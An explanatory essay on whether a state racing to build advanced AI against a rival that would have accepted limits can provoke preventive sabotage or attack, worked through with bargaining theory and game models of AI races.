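# How an unneeded AI lead can provoke preventive action by a rival

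## The claim and the terms it needs

Preventive action is sabotage, coercion or attack by which one state tries to stop another from becoming stronger later, for example by wrecking a reactor that might yield a bomb in six years. Preemptive action responds to an attack that a state believes is imminent, for example by bombing missiles while enemy crews are fuelling them. Political scientists have long considered the preventive motive one of the causes of war, because a state that expects to decline may prefer to fight now rather than later from a weaker position. In the past few years, writers on artificial intelligence have asked whether competition between the United States and China could create the same motive, with data centers as the targets instead of reactors.

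Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. The fear is that either would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to impose its preferred outcome on all rivals and to keep that ability. No AI may be able to do this. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the leader would first have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. James Fearon, a political scientist writing in the collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, thinks this is hopeless against a well-prepared nuclear power, which can use decoys, random movement and alternative delivery systems against an attacker that can never rehearse the actual attack. But preventive action depends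 on what the rival believes. Karl Mueller, a RAND researcher, argues in the same collection that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than the actual rate of progress towards it.

A frontier AI project, meaning one that trains the most capable models of its day, has physical parts that a rival can attack. It needs advanced chips, a large share of which come from Taiwan; data centers with cooling for the chips; power plants and transmission lines; researchers and engineers; and the model weights, the numbers that training produces and the finished system uses to run. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a ladder of attacks on these parts, from espionage and insiders who tamper with weights or training data, through open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants, up to strikes on data centers. It proposes a deterrence regime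 based on this ladder, called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Mueller lists what enthusiasts expect AGI to provide, including military and cyber power that nobody can defend against, a shield against nuclear attack, growth fast enough to transform the distribution of power, and tools for manipulating a rival's politics. A government that believed in even one of these would have reason to fear a rival's lead.

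### Five steps

The claim that an unneeded lead can provoke preventive action has five steps.

1. A state races: it tries to build the most powerful AI systems well before anyone else does.
2. Its rival would have accepted limits on building them if the state had accepted limits too.
3. Because of the race, the rival now expects to fall far behind, perhaps for good.
4. The leader cannot bind its future self to leave the rival unharmed.
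5. Acting early looks better to the rival than waiting.

Either the United States or China can be the leader. An accommodating rival is one that would have kept to limits if the other side had too. An unneeded lead is one sought by racing against such a rival. If the rival would have raced anyway, the danger of preventive action may be just as great, but the leader could not have avoided a contest by holding back.

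*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper against an American race to superintelligence, identifies three circumstances in which a racing state might escape attack: the rival does not grasp what superintelligence would mean, cannot see how far the leader has got, or thinks it may win the race itself. It argues that none is very reassuring. If the rival does not grasp what superintelligence would mean, the leader has no reason to race. A project that needs so many chips and so much electricity is hard to keep secret. And a rival that thinks it may win must be so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety. The first reply is the weakest, because it assumes that fear of the rival is the only motive for racing. A state whose companies race for profit could alarm a rival that had not been thinking about superintelligence at all.

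Different kinds of evidence bear on different parts of the causal chain. Formal models can show whether an attack follows from assumptions about a rival's preferences. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, which RAND published in 2025, models the choice to accelerate as a trade-off between the perceived gains of being first and the perceived risks. No such model can establish that Beijing or Washington has the preferences it assumes. That requires evidence of what governments fund, forbid and offer each other. This record is much better evidence of whether a state is racing than of whether its rival would have accepted limits, because once the race is on, nobody can observe how the rival would have responded to restraint. Laboratory experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter can pay subjects so that mutual restraint is their best outcome, and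 then see whether they attack anyone who pulls ahead, but the subjects are not governments.

War games give some idea of how people come to expect a rival to gain a lasting lead and what they then recommend. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercise, players' views of the first-mover advantage from AGI shaped how seriously they took options that would help American AI development but reduce stability with China. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hinder China's progress or speed up America's. History is a better guide to whether declining states strike early or usually wait, and to whether a stronger state's promises reassured anyone. Expert assessments matter most for judging whether an attack on an AI project would work. If it would not, acting early can hardly look better than waiting.

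### Promises, windows and two kinds of restraint

A commitment problem exists when a bargain that both sides would prefer to conflict fails because one of them will later have reason and power to break it. Suppose the leader promises to leave its rival alone. The rival has to judge what that promise will be worth after the power shift, meaning the change over time in what each side could win by fighting. Patell and Guest explain why the answer may be "very little". A penalty that would deter the leader today, such as a damaged reputation, may look trivial beside the gains from dominance, so an aggressive leader can pretend to be peaceful and break its word later. In a game model, a player's type is its hidden preferences, here whether the leader would exploit its advantage. Most signaling models hold type fixed, but the leader's type can change because officials leave office and those who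 stay may become more ambitious as their power grows. Candor alone does not solve the problem, since both sides can know all the facts about the present and still fail to reach a bargain. Bargaining theory has an inequality for how large the shift must be before a rational state attacks.

Saying that the leader "cannot" bind itself is still a little too strong. The same paper notes that a rival may doubt whether a decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether the leader is about to get one, and whether the leader would use it to threaten the rival's survival. The rival may also expect to catch up within some years. Such a rival needs only enough reassurance to keep it from attacking, and only until its position improves.

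The closing window is the period in which a declining state can still stop the power shift with losses it can bear. Katzke and Futerman reason that an attack over superintelligence has to come before the leader finishes the system, because if a rival could still deter the leader afterwards, the leader would not have a decisive advantage. (They call such attacks preemptive, but by the definitions above they are preventive.) However, a rival may see no reason to attack during this period. Mueller suggests that China's leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, collect the results by espionage, and rely on using the technology more effectively. In that case, a strike would destroy what China's spies were trying to collect.

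Writers on this subject use "restraint" in two senses. Development restraint, which Katzke and Futerman want, is agreeing not to build the most powerful AI systems, or to build them more slowly. Restraint in use, which Patell and Guest have in mind, is holding powerful AI but not using it to threaten a rival's survival. An accommodating rival is willing to compromise on development, but it has not agreed to live under another state's superintelligence, however well behaved. If a leader races first and promises good conduct afterwards, the rival may value that promise much less than development restraint.

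The two senses also face different obstacles. Restraint in use has to survive the commitment problem after the leader has become dominant. Development restraint changes the balance of power less, but each side has to be able to check on the other. Katzke and Futerman expect that to be feasible because a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and would not be part of the wider economy. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, take nearly the opposite view, that civilian and military AI are so entangled that inspectors would have to look into a state's military and economic secrets. They are describing AI as it exists, whereas Katzke and Futerman are describing a project that nobody has yet built in the form they imagine. Vaynman and Volpe's starting assumption seems better, because most frontier development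 now takes place inside companies that also sell the results.

In a security dilemma, the measures one state takes for its own safety make a rival less safe. The rival responds with measures of its own, and both end up less safe, although neither wanted more than security. AI can easily create this dilemma. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) observe in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that nobody can count AI power the way they count planes or missiles, so two governments may well disagree about who is ahead. They also think that talk of a race can help start one. On their reading, which others dispute, China does not obviously act as if it is racing to superintelligence, but it may feel compelled to start if the American account of a race takes hold. Better information about motives would ease a security dilemma, but a commitment problem can persist even when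 the rival knows present motives perfectly, because it worries about future ones.

### Four cases

A state that decides whether to race does not know for certain which sort of rival it has. There are four possibilities.

| | The rival is accommodating | The rival would race anyway |
|---|---|---|
| The state races | The state seeks an unneeded lead. The rival, which would have held back, faces decline and acquires a motive for preventive action. | Both race. Whichever side falls behind acquires the motive, and both are tempted to cut corners on safety. |
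| The state holds back | Mutual limits hold. Cheating, or the suspicion of it, can still produce a motive for preventive action. | The rival pulls ahead. The state that held back is now the declining one, with a motive to attack. |

Katzke and Futerman model the choice between racing and cooperating as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does and to race if the other races. In their illustrative payoffs, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race; if only one races, the racer gets 2 and the other side 0. (Their printed table gives this ordering only if the column player's payoff is read first.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks the probability *p* that its rival will hold back is above 1/9, because 10*p* then exceeds 2*p* + (1 − *p*). This threshold depends on the illustrative payoffs and shouldn't be taken as an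 estimate. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a lone racer does better than it would under mutual restraint, so holding back isn't worthwhile however confident a state is that its rival will do the same. A rival with those preferences belongs in the right-hand column.

But the game has only two moves, racing and holding back. The low payoff for racing reflects the risk of attack, along with the risks of losing control of the system and of concentrating power at home. The game therefore assumes the danger that the five-step chain is supposed to explain.

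Advocates of racing are right to worry about the lower right-hand cell. A state that holds back alone changes places with its rival, and must itself choose between a preventive attack and trusting a promise that the rival may not keep. But the side that is ahead can also have a motive to attack, so a successful racer might end up as the attacker. Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, judge the probability of war low in absolute terms, but find it relatively more likely that a state would fight to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

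The two rows are also a simplification. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend a strategy that fits neither row. The United States would make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled military threats, without trying to win the race or restrict its pace.

### What the race adds to the risk

The cost of an unneeded lead, for present purposes, is the difference between the upper and lower cells of the left-hand column. In symbols, with an accommodating rival given throughout,

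$$C = P(\text{preventive action} \mid \text{race}) - P(\text{preventive action} \mid \text{hold back}).$$

Suppose, for illustration, that the rival would act with a probability of 6% if the state raced and 2% if it held back. The race then accounts for four of the six percentage points. *C* is this difference in probability, so a government weighing the race would have to multiply it by the harm it expects from preventive action. A single figure can mislead because preventive action ranges from quiet sabotage to missile strikes. Racing might add a great deal to the chance of a cyberattack on a training run and almost nothing to the chance that a data center is bombed.

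The second probability is above zero for several reasons. The rival cannot be sure that the state is holding back, especially if Vaynman and Volpe are right about inspection. It may also distrust the state's companies. Patell and Guest cite research on how Chinese military researchers viewed AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The military researchers treated a private firm's abilities as an extension of American state power. A government could therefore halt its own program in good faith and still alarm a rival that was watching its firms. Limits on building may only slow the power shift, since Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms could eventually make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. The rival's leadership can also change its mind about limits, just as the leading state can about its promises.

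Attacks on AI sites can happen for other reasons. Mueller notes that in a war over Taiwan, either side might attack the other's AI sector to coerce its opponent or weaken it militarily or economically. Such an attack need not stem from fear of a future AI lead, so counting it as a harm caused by racing would inflate *C*.

The definition does not guarantee that *C* is positive. In the opening essay of the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long, murky period before AGI in which states misjudge each other's abilities and intentions, and that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. If she is right, some ways of racing would lower the chance of preventive action. But her argument depends on transparency as much as speed, and a state that believes it is competing for a decisive advantage has strong reasons to hide its progress. Transparency might also make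 preventive action more likely by showing a rival that is clearly losing how little time it has left to act.

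## Bargaining theory: why a shift in power can make war rational

Wars kill people and destroy property that the winner would have liked to keep. Both governments would have done better to agree at the start on whatever settlement the war ends in. They know this in advance, so it is hard to explain why rational governments ever fight. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) set out the puzzle in this form, and much of the later formal work on preventive war builds on his answer.

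In his example, two players have to divide $100. Each can refuse to bargain and pay $20 to fight, with a 50% chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player. Any split that gives both players more than $30 is better for both than fighting, so one player could get anywhere from $31 to $69.

The same thing holds for states. Let the prize in dispute have a value of 1, and let *x* be the share that goes to state A. A would win a war with probability *p*, and fighting would cost the two states $c_A$ and $c_B$. A then expects $p - c_A$ from a war, and B expects $1 - p - c_B$. If both states are neutral about risk, they both prefer peace at any division for which

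$$p - c_A < x < p + c_B.$$

This interval is the bargaining range. Its width, $c_A + c_B$, is what the two states together save by not fighting. Costs are measured relative to the stakes, so a state with little to gain from winning has a high cost even if it would lose few soldiers. When A gets stronger, *p* rises and the whole interval moves in A's favor without closing, so A gets better terms, but this doesn't yet explain why either state would fight.

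The usual explanation of preventive war, in which a declining state attacks now because it fears an attack later, therefore leaves two questions unanswered. A later war would be wasteful too, so why should the declining state expect one? And why doesn't the rising state, which has good reason to avoid a war while it is still weak, offer its rival enough concessions to prevent an attack?

### Why a bargain can fail

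Fearon finds two good explanations for why bargains fail. The first is private information combined with a reason to lie about it. Before its war with Russia in 1904, Japan's government knew its forces were much better than the Russians thought. It could not convey this by announcing it, because the Russians would not have believed it, and explaining how it meant to win would have spoiled the plan. The second explanation is the commitment problem.

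He also allows, with less enthusiasm, that states may fight over something they cannot divide. This possibility matters here because people who expect superintelligence to give one state lasting control over the others tend to think of the prize as all or nothing. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, shows that indivisibility alone does not explain why states fight instead of bargaining. If war would give the prize to A with probability *p*, the two states could hold a lottery with the same odds, and both would be better off because they would avoid the losses of war. But the loser would have no reason to honor the draw, so Powell counts indivisibility as one more commitment problem. If he is right, anyone who argues that two states would fight over dominance because they cannot share it also has to explain why they could not agree in advance on who gets it, or agree that nobody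 does.

Powell doubts that missing information explains as much war as the formal literature had assumed. In the standard models of private information, states that learned everything about each other would stop fighting. But in 1939 the British government became less willing to accommodate Hitler as it became surer of what he wanted. Powell concedes that German uncertainty about Britain may have affected when the war began, but he thinks the two governments would eventually have fought even with perfect knowledge of each other's aims.

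### When a declining state attacks

Fearon's model shows how large a power shift has to be before the rising state's inability to bind itself leads to war.

Suppose that two states divide a prize worth 1 in every period, without end. The symbols are as follows.

- $p_1$ is the declining state's chance of winning a war today, and $p_2$ is its chance from the next period onward. (Fearon uses the rising state's odds, which are one minus these.)
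- *d*, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount factor. A benefit that arrives one period later counts for *d* times as much.
- *c* is the declining state's cost of fighting a war, which it pays once.

The winner of a war keeps the prize in all later periods. Holding it forever is worth 1 + *d* + *d*² + …, which adds up to 1/(1 − *d*). The declining state can therefore expect the following from a war today:

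$$\frac{p_1}{1-d} - c.$$

The value of peace to the declining state depends on what it will get from the next period onward. The rising state will then be stronger, and it will offer just enough to make the declining state prefer acceptance to war. A war at that point would be worth $p_2/(1-d) - c$ to the declining state, so that is what it will get. If this number is negative, it will get zero, because the rising state cannot take more than the whole prize.

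Now go back to today. The rising state wants to avoid an attack, and the most it can hand over is the entire prize for the current period, worth 1. It would gladly promise more for later, but later it will have no reason to pay. The best peace that the declining state can count on is therefore worth 1 plus the discounted value of next period's terms, and it attacks if

$$\frac{p_1}{1-d} - c \;>\; 1 + d\cdot\max\!\left(0,\; \frac{p_2}{1-d} - c\right).$$

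When next period's terms are above zero, this simplifies to $p_1 - d\,p_2 > (1-d) + c(1-d)^2$, which is Fearon's condition written in terms of the declining state's odds.

The numbers in this example are invented. Let *d* = 0.9, so that holding the prize forever is worth 10, and let $p_1$ = 0.5 and *c* = 1. An attack today is then worth 5 − 1 = 4, while the best peace is worth 1 + 0.9 × (10$p_2$ − 1), or 0.1 + 9$p_2$. The declining state attacks if $p_2$ is below 0.433, so a drop of about seven percentage points in its chance of winning is enough to cause a war.

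| Cost of war, *c* | Value of attacking today | The declining state attacks if |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | $p_2$ is below 0.433 |
| 3 | 2 | $p_2$ is below 0.411 |
| 4 or more | 1 or less | never |

Tripling the cost of war, *c*, from 1 to 3 hardly moves the threshold, because it lowers the declining state's payoff from peace as well as from attacking today. The state's threat to fight tomorrow is worth less, so the rising state will make it a worse offer. The value of attacking falls by 2 and the value of peace falls by 1.8, so the two effects nearly cancel. Once *c* reaches 4, however, an attack is worth no more than a single period of the prize. The rising state can hand that over today, so the declining state has no motive for war, however far it expects to fall.

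### What revives the motive

A war between two nuclear powers could easily harm each of them more than losing everything in dispute would, so on these assumptions a declining nuclear power concedes rather than fights. But the assumptions also limit what the declining state can lose in peace to whatever is in dispute.

A government that expects its rival to acquire superintelligence may fear something worse, such as the end of its regime or of the state itself. Suppose that defeat in the next period gives the declining state a payoff of −20 instead of zero, and that $p_2$ is close to zero, so it has almost no chance of resisting. Peace is now worth 1 − 0.9 × 20 = −17. An attack today is still worth 5 − *c*, which is better than peace whenever *c* is below 22. The declining state would attack even if the cost of war were twice the value of the whole prize, because it expects to lose more by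 waiting.

The figure of 22 assumes that losing today's war brings no penalty of this kind. If losing today also carries a penalty of 20, the ceiling drops to 12, which is still three times the original 4. The ceiling rises even if the rival is unsure that it would be treated this way. If it puts the chance of such treatment at *q*, and a defeat today carries no penalty, the ceiling is 4 + 18*q*, so a 10% chance raises it from 4 to 5.8.

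So the prospect of a very destructive war suppresses the motive for preventive war, and fear for survival revives it. For AI, this means the rival's beliefs about how the leader will later behave matter at least as much as its beliefs about the leader's strength. A rival has little reason to risk a nuclear war if it expects only a hard bargain from a dominant United States or China, but it may have a reason if it expects to be destroyed.

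In Fearon's model the winner of a war keeps the prize forever, but a strike on a data center may only slow the leader down. With the same numbers, postponing a loss of 20 from the next period to the one after is worth 18 − 16.2 = 1.8 today. An attack that just delays the leader therefore makes sense only if the attacker loses little by it or can repeat it, which favors sabotage over missiles. The ceiling of 22 applies only to an attack that could settle the contest.

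Fearon is fairly cautious about whether leaders actually reason this way. He thinks fear of Russia's growing army made German leaders more willing to risk war in 1914. Russia could hardly have promised to stay out of the Balkans once it was stronger, because Austria-Hungary would then have had to accept a more aggressive Russian policy. But the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia, so he doubts that the preventive motive produced the war by itself. He also knows of no clear case in which a government took an opponent's refusal to back down as a sign that its own chances in a war were worse than it had thought. Rational leaders should draw that conclusion if private information about military strength matters as much as theorists suppose.

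Other writers doubt that these conditions are enough to predict a war. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether war breaks out in a given case is partly a matter of chance. *When Are Power Shifts Dangerous?*, which examines twelve power shifts among great powers between 1860 and 1945, argues that the deciding factor is the declining state's military strategy. A state that plans a war of maneuver is likely to attack, while one that plans a war of attrition accepts the shift. This is broadly consistent with the inequality, since a plan for a quick victory raises $p_1$ and lowers *c*. But it does suggest that generals' optimism can give a state a motive to attack when the true odds would not.

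The inequality is probably best understood as describing when a government has a motive to attack, and what would make that motive stronger or weaker. Researchers can test whether people act on such a motive, for example in experiments with paid subjects. A government may also attack out of panic or pride when the inequality does not hold, and the model does not explain those cases.

### Large shifts and fast ones

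Powell derives a more general condition. Let *B* be the total value of everything the two states will divide from now on. Let $M_R$ and $M_D$ be what the rising and the declining state could each secure by fighting today, and let $M_R'$ be what the rising state could secure by fighting in the next period. Bargaining breaks down if

$$d\,M_R' - M_R \;>\; B - (M_R + M_D).$$

The left side measures how fast power is shifting. The right side is the bargaining surplus, which is what is left after each state gets as much as it could by fighting. The rising state must offer its rival at least what the rival could win by fighting now, but it can credibly promise only what it won't be able to take back once it is stronger. If power shifts by more than the surplus, no credible promise is large enough, and the states can end up at war even when both understand all of this.

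This condition is harder to meet than Fearon's, because Powell lets the declining state keep whatever the two sides save by avoiding war in the next period. In the numerical example, with a war cost of 1 for each side, the declining state would attack only if $p_2$ fell below 0.233, compared with 0.433 before. If war cost each side more than about 2.1, it would never attack. Which assumption suits AI better depends on how much a war would still cost the rising state, because that determines how much the declining state can keep. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could win at almost no cost to itself, so its rival would have almost nothing to keep, and Fearon's more pessimistic figures would be about right. If the leader is strong but still vulnerable to retaliation, Powell's figures seem to fit better.

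When the states are very patient and war destroys a share *s* of the prize, Powell's condition implies that the declining state attacks if its chance of winning drops by more than *s*/(1 − *s*) in one period. If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the drop has to exceed 25 percentage points. A state that starts at even odds cannot drop by more than 50 points, so no shift is large enough to make it attack if war destroys a third of the prize or more.

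Whether war is rational depends on the size of the drop within one period, which is roughly the time a state needs to notice its decline, negotiate and, if that fails, attack. A fall from 50% to zero in ten steps of five points, one per period, would never reach the 25-point threshold, even though a sudden collapse to zero would. The declining state would concede a little more each period instead of attacking. A leader whose AI improved steadily over a decade would thus be much less likely to provoke a war than one that made the same gains in a few months.

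Slow progress can still contain a jump large enough to cause war. Powell discusses an earlier model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory that makes its owner stronger. As long as each small concession changes the odds only a little, the weaker state keeps conceding and there is no war. If one concession includes a mountain pass or a river line that sharply improves the other side's chances, the weaker state may fight to keep it. In Powell's version, where war always destroys a share of the prize, the jump has to exceed *s*/(1 − *s*), the same threshold as before. AI progress may contain a similar jump. If rivals believed that some level of capability would give the leader a permanent advantage, they might tolerate years of American or Chinese progress and attack shortly before the leader reached that level.

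He finds the same mechanism in preemptive war. A state that bargains instead of striking first gives its opponent the chance to do so, which is also a sudden shift of power. If AI made surprise attacks more effective, it could create this danger even between states whose long-term strength was not changing.

Powell adds two reasons for war that do not require the state itself to decline, one of which is the cost of deterring an enemy. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that an indefinite effort to keep ahead of the Soviet Union could drive the United States either to war or to some form of dictatorship. He thought his government might then have to consider whether it had a duty to start the war at the most favorable moment. Powell's model supports this concern. When attackers have no special advantage and states are patient, at least one state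 prefers war if the cost of fighting is less than the two sides' combined cost of deterring each other. A rival that kept up in an AI race could also have this motive if keeping up required ruinous spending for decades.

The other route to war is through domestic politics. A ruling faction may reject a settlement that is good for the country if winning a war would improve its chances of staying in power. The faction out of power is willing to compensate it for choosing peace, but cannot be trusted to do so after taking over.

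### Power shifts that states choose

In Fearon's basic model, power shifts regardless of what the rising state wants. This assumption fits rapid population or economic growth better than a weapons program, which a government can cancel. If growing stronger will get the rising state attacked, why doesn't it limit how strong it becomes?

Fearon himself notes that under the classical balance of power in Europe, a state that gained territory was supposed to let the others make compensating gains, and sometimes did. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, formalized this idea. In his model, two states bargain over how to divide both a territory and the resources, such as weapons or troop positions, that determine who would win a war. He proves that every equilibrium is peaceful, however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise have been. (An equilibrium here is a pair of strategies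 that contain no threat or promise a state would fail to carry out.) The other state does not have to trust a state that hands over resources, because that state will no longer have the power to break its word.

The rising state can gain from such a deal even though it ends up weaker than it could have been. Suppose, using the earlier numbers and a war cost of 1 for each side, that growth would cut the rival's odds of winning to 0.2. The rival attacks, and each side can expect 4. Now suppose the rising state gives up enough capability to keep the rival's odds at 0.45. The rival can then count on 10 × 0.45 − 1 = 3.5 from the next period onward. It will accept 85% of the prize today, because 0.85 + 0.9 × 3.5 equals the 4 it could get by attacking. The rising state gets the rest, which is worth 6, instead of the 4 it could expect from war.

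To compensate its rival, an AI leader could offer a share of the revenue from its systems or cheap access to them, but a dominant leader could stop either whenever it liked. Compensation in chips, or in anything else that keeps the rival able to resist, would last longer because the leader could not easily take it back. The objection that states can always pay each other off therefore holds only when the payment changes who would win a later fight.

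Chadefaux gives many historical examples of states bargaining over power. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the removal of missiles from Cuba in 1962, and in 1987 they agreed by treaty to give up a class of nuclear missiles. After the Second World War, France, Germany and their neighbors pooled their coal and steel. He also cites the French prime minister's order on July 30, 1914, to withdraw troops ten kilometers from the German border, but within a week the two countries were at war. The withdrawal could ease fear of a French attack, but not Germany's fear of Russian growth.

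According to Chadefaux, states may fail to make such a bargain because third parties, domestic politics and fungibility can make the disadvantages of negotiating over power too great. Third parties matter because a state that gives up capability to reassure one rival becomes weaker against all its rivals. The United States would have to consider Russia before giving chips to China, and China would have similar worries about India. Bargaining can also fail if one side values the future more than the other.

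Fungibility is probably the harder problem for AI, because the chips that might train a superintelligence also run search engines, drug research and customer service. In Chadefaux's basic model, resources matter only for fighting, so a state that gives up cannons loses nothing else. Limiting chips would cost the leading state money as well as reduce its power, and its government would have to explain the loss to companies and voters. If a superintelligence project could be separated from ordinary commercial AI, as advocates of restraint hope, the situation would be closer to his model. Otherwise, the losses from the bargain may exceed the losses it prevents.

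### Seen and unseen arms programs

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, relax Chadefaux's assumption that states can see everything. They start by observing that most large, rapid power shifts come from decisions to invest in arms rather than from economic growth that a government cannot control. If a rival can see such an investment perfectly, there is peace, because the would-be investor knows that its rival would attack before the weapons were ready and so doesn't start. Proposals for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction rely on the same deterrent effect, with sabotage of data centers in place of war.

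If a state can hide the investment, it may be tempted to finish it in secret and reveal only the result. Its rival knows this and may attack on suspicion alone, because it may not get proof until the weapons are ready.

This can produce a rational war against a state that was not building anything. Suppose, again for illustration, that the suspicious state would lose 5 by attacking and 20 by letting a real program succeed. It should attack once it puts the chance that the program exists above 5/20, or 25%. If it attacks whenever the chance is 30%, and its estimates are accurate, seven out of ten of these attacks will hit a state with no program. The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows that this can happen, since Iraq no longer had the weapons programs that Washington feared. A means of attack that reduces the attacker's losses makes such mistakes more likely. If the loss from attacking falls from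 5 to 2, the threshold falls from 25% to 10%, and a state that acts near the threshold will be wrong about nine times out of ten.

A rival can see only part of an AI project. Satellite photos can show a data center, its cooling equipment and its power lines, but not whether the chips inside are training a dangerous new system or answering customers' questions. A better algorithm may leave no outward trace. A rival can therefore know that the leader could be racing, but often not whether it is. Cyberattacks also cost less than invasions. Debs and Monteiro's reasoning implies that this combination should worry a leader that is holding back as well as one that is racing.

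### The bargain that an unneeded lead gives up

In the terms of Chadefaux's model, an accommodating rival was ready to bargain over power, and the leader chose the power shift instead. This makes an unneeded lead different from Russia's growth before 1914, which no Russian government could have stopped at will. If the rival then attacks, it is still partly because a dominant leader cannot bind itself, but the leader would not have needed to bind itself if it had not sought dominance.

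The bargain only had to keep the rival's expected decline small enough. In the example with *c* = 1, any agreement that kept $p_2$ above 0.433 would have prevented war, so the leader could still have gained some ground, though not too quickly. The leader would also have had to let the rival verify that it was complying. An agreement that the rival could not verify would bring back the danger of an attack on suspicion, perhaps in a milder form, since the rival would have seen some evidence of good faith.

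A bargain may also exist without the leader knowing about it. A rival will propose limits whether it wants them or wants time to catch up. Chadefaux's theorem doesn't help the leader distinguish these motives, because it assumes that states know each other's preferences.

With perfect information, a leader would not race openly against a rival that was able and willing to attack, because it would foresee the attack and choose the limits instead. When a state does race openly, it may have judged correctly that its rival cannot attack without unbearable losses, or it may have decided that winning is worth some risk of war. Otherwise it has misjudged the rival, failing to see either that the rival would have accepted limits or that the rival would rather fight than fall behind.

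## Models of an AI leader that has misjudged its rival

A leader that misjudges its rival is wrong about which game the two are playing. Most game-theory models of AI competition let each side choose only between racing and holding back, and only a few let the rival attack.

Whether a rival would keep to limits depends on what it would gain by breaking them. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* uses nuclear weapons as an example. Suppose that a state loses 1 by building a bomb, but can take 2 from its opponent if it alone has one. A lone builder then gains 1 overall and its opponent loses 2. If both build, each loses 1. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each state does better by building whatever the other does, so both build, although both would have preferred that neither did.

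The decision to fire the weapons is different, because if each side can destroy the other in reply, neither wants to fire as long as it expects the other not to. This is a trust dilemma, also called a trust game, stag hunt or coordination game. It has two stable outcomes, one in which both sides hold fire and one in which both fire, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do. A side with a decisive strategic advantage would not have to fear a reply, so it would lose this reason to hold fire. Much therefore depends on which game states are playing when they decide whether to build superintelligence.

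### Racing or holding back

Katzke and Futerman argue that building superintelligence is a trust game too. They borrow two assumptions from advocates of an American race: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and states care above all about survival. They conclude from these assumptions that a race is so dangerous that each state would rather nobody built superintelligence.

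A state that wants only to survive may still race if it misjudges its rival. In one example, the United States is about to finish a superintelligence and estimates a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it stops, it estimates a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers just as bad, so it builds. If the true chance were 5%, because China was also ready to stop, the United States would have doubled its own risk of ruin by misjudging China. The example leaves out the chance that China attacks before the system is finished. If the risk of a ruinous war added more than ten percentage points to the danger of building, the United States should stop even if the 20% estimate were correct.

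In the model's illustrative payoffs, mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state and racing alone only 2, because racing alone risks an attack by the rival. So a state needs to be only one-ninth sure that its rival will hold back before doing the same. A leader that ignored the danger of attack might value racing alone at 9, and would then hold back only if it was more than half sure. If it valued racing alone above 10, it would think it was in a prisoner's dilemma and never hold back. A leader that underestimates its rival's readiness to attack will therefore ask for much more proof that the rival accepts limits.

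Katzke and Futerman suggest that one state could start by promising to hold back if the other does. In a trust game, nothing has to force the state to keep this promise, because a state that expects its rival to hold back wants to do the same. The promise would also work in a prisoner's dilemma, but only if it were enforced. If they are right that Washington and Beijing are in a trust game, the two governments mainly need ways to check that the other is holding back.

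*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) leaves open which game the two countries are playing. Each country chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one. One of them is certain to develop AGI first and get *A*, and the other gets *B*. If they choose the same pace, they have even chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the other has a smaller chance, *x*. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm *k*, which covers misuse, loss of control and conflict between great powers.

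If the other country keeps to the baseline, accelerating raises a country's chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − *x* but brings on the shared cost. It pays if

$$(0.5 - x)(A - B) > k.$$

When this holds, accelerating is better whatever the other country does, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma. When *k* is larger, it is a trust game.

With invented values of *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, the left side is 1.6. Suppose that both countries put *k* at 3, so each would hold back if the other did, but the leader thinks its rival puts *k* at only 1. The leader expects the rival to accelerate and so accelerates itself. The rival then accelerates too, because it loses *k* either way and staying at the baseline would only lower its chance of being first. Each country ends up with 3 instead of 6. The leader will also see its rival racing and think it was right, because it can't tell from the outside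 whether the rival would always have raced or raced only because the leader did.

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries have the same information and see the same risks, so the leader in their model cannot misjudge its rival. They list this assumption among those that later work might drop.

They also study a version in which the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives, and earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. If *n* is the chance that a round passes without AGI, countries with fixed strategies can sustain mutual restraint when

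$$\frac{1-n}{n}\Big[(0.5-x)(A-B)-k\Big] < \text{what holding back together earns per round, minus what racing alone earns.}$$

With the same invented numbers but *k* = 1, the bracket is 0.6. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, holding back has to yield only 0.07 more per round than racing alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to yield 0.6 more, so restraint gets harder to sustain as AGI gets nearer. Commercial AI may not meet even the lower threshold, because a company that releases a stronger model sooner can usually expect to earn more before AGI arrives. Countries can make restraint easier to sustain if each threatens to race forever once the other has raced. If AGI is far enough off, the threat works as long as holding back together yields more per round than racing together.

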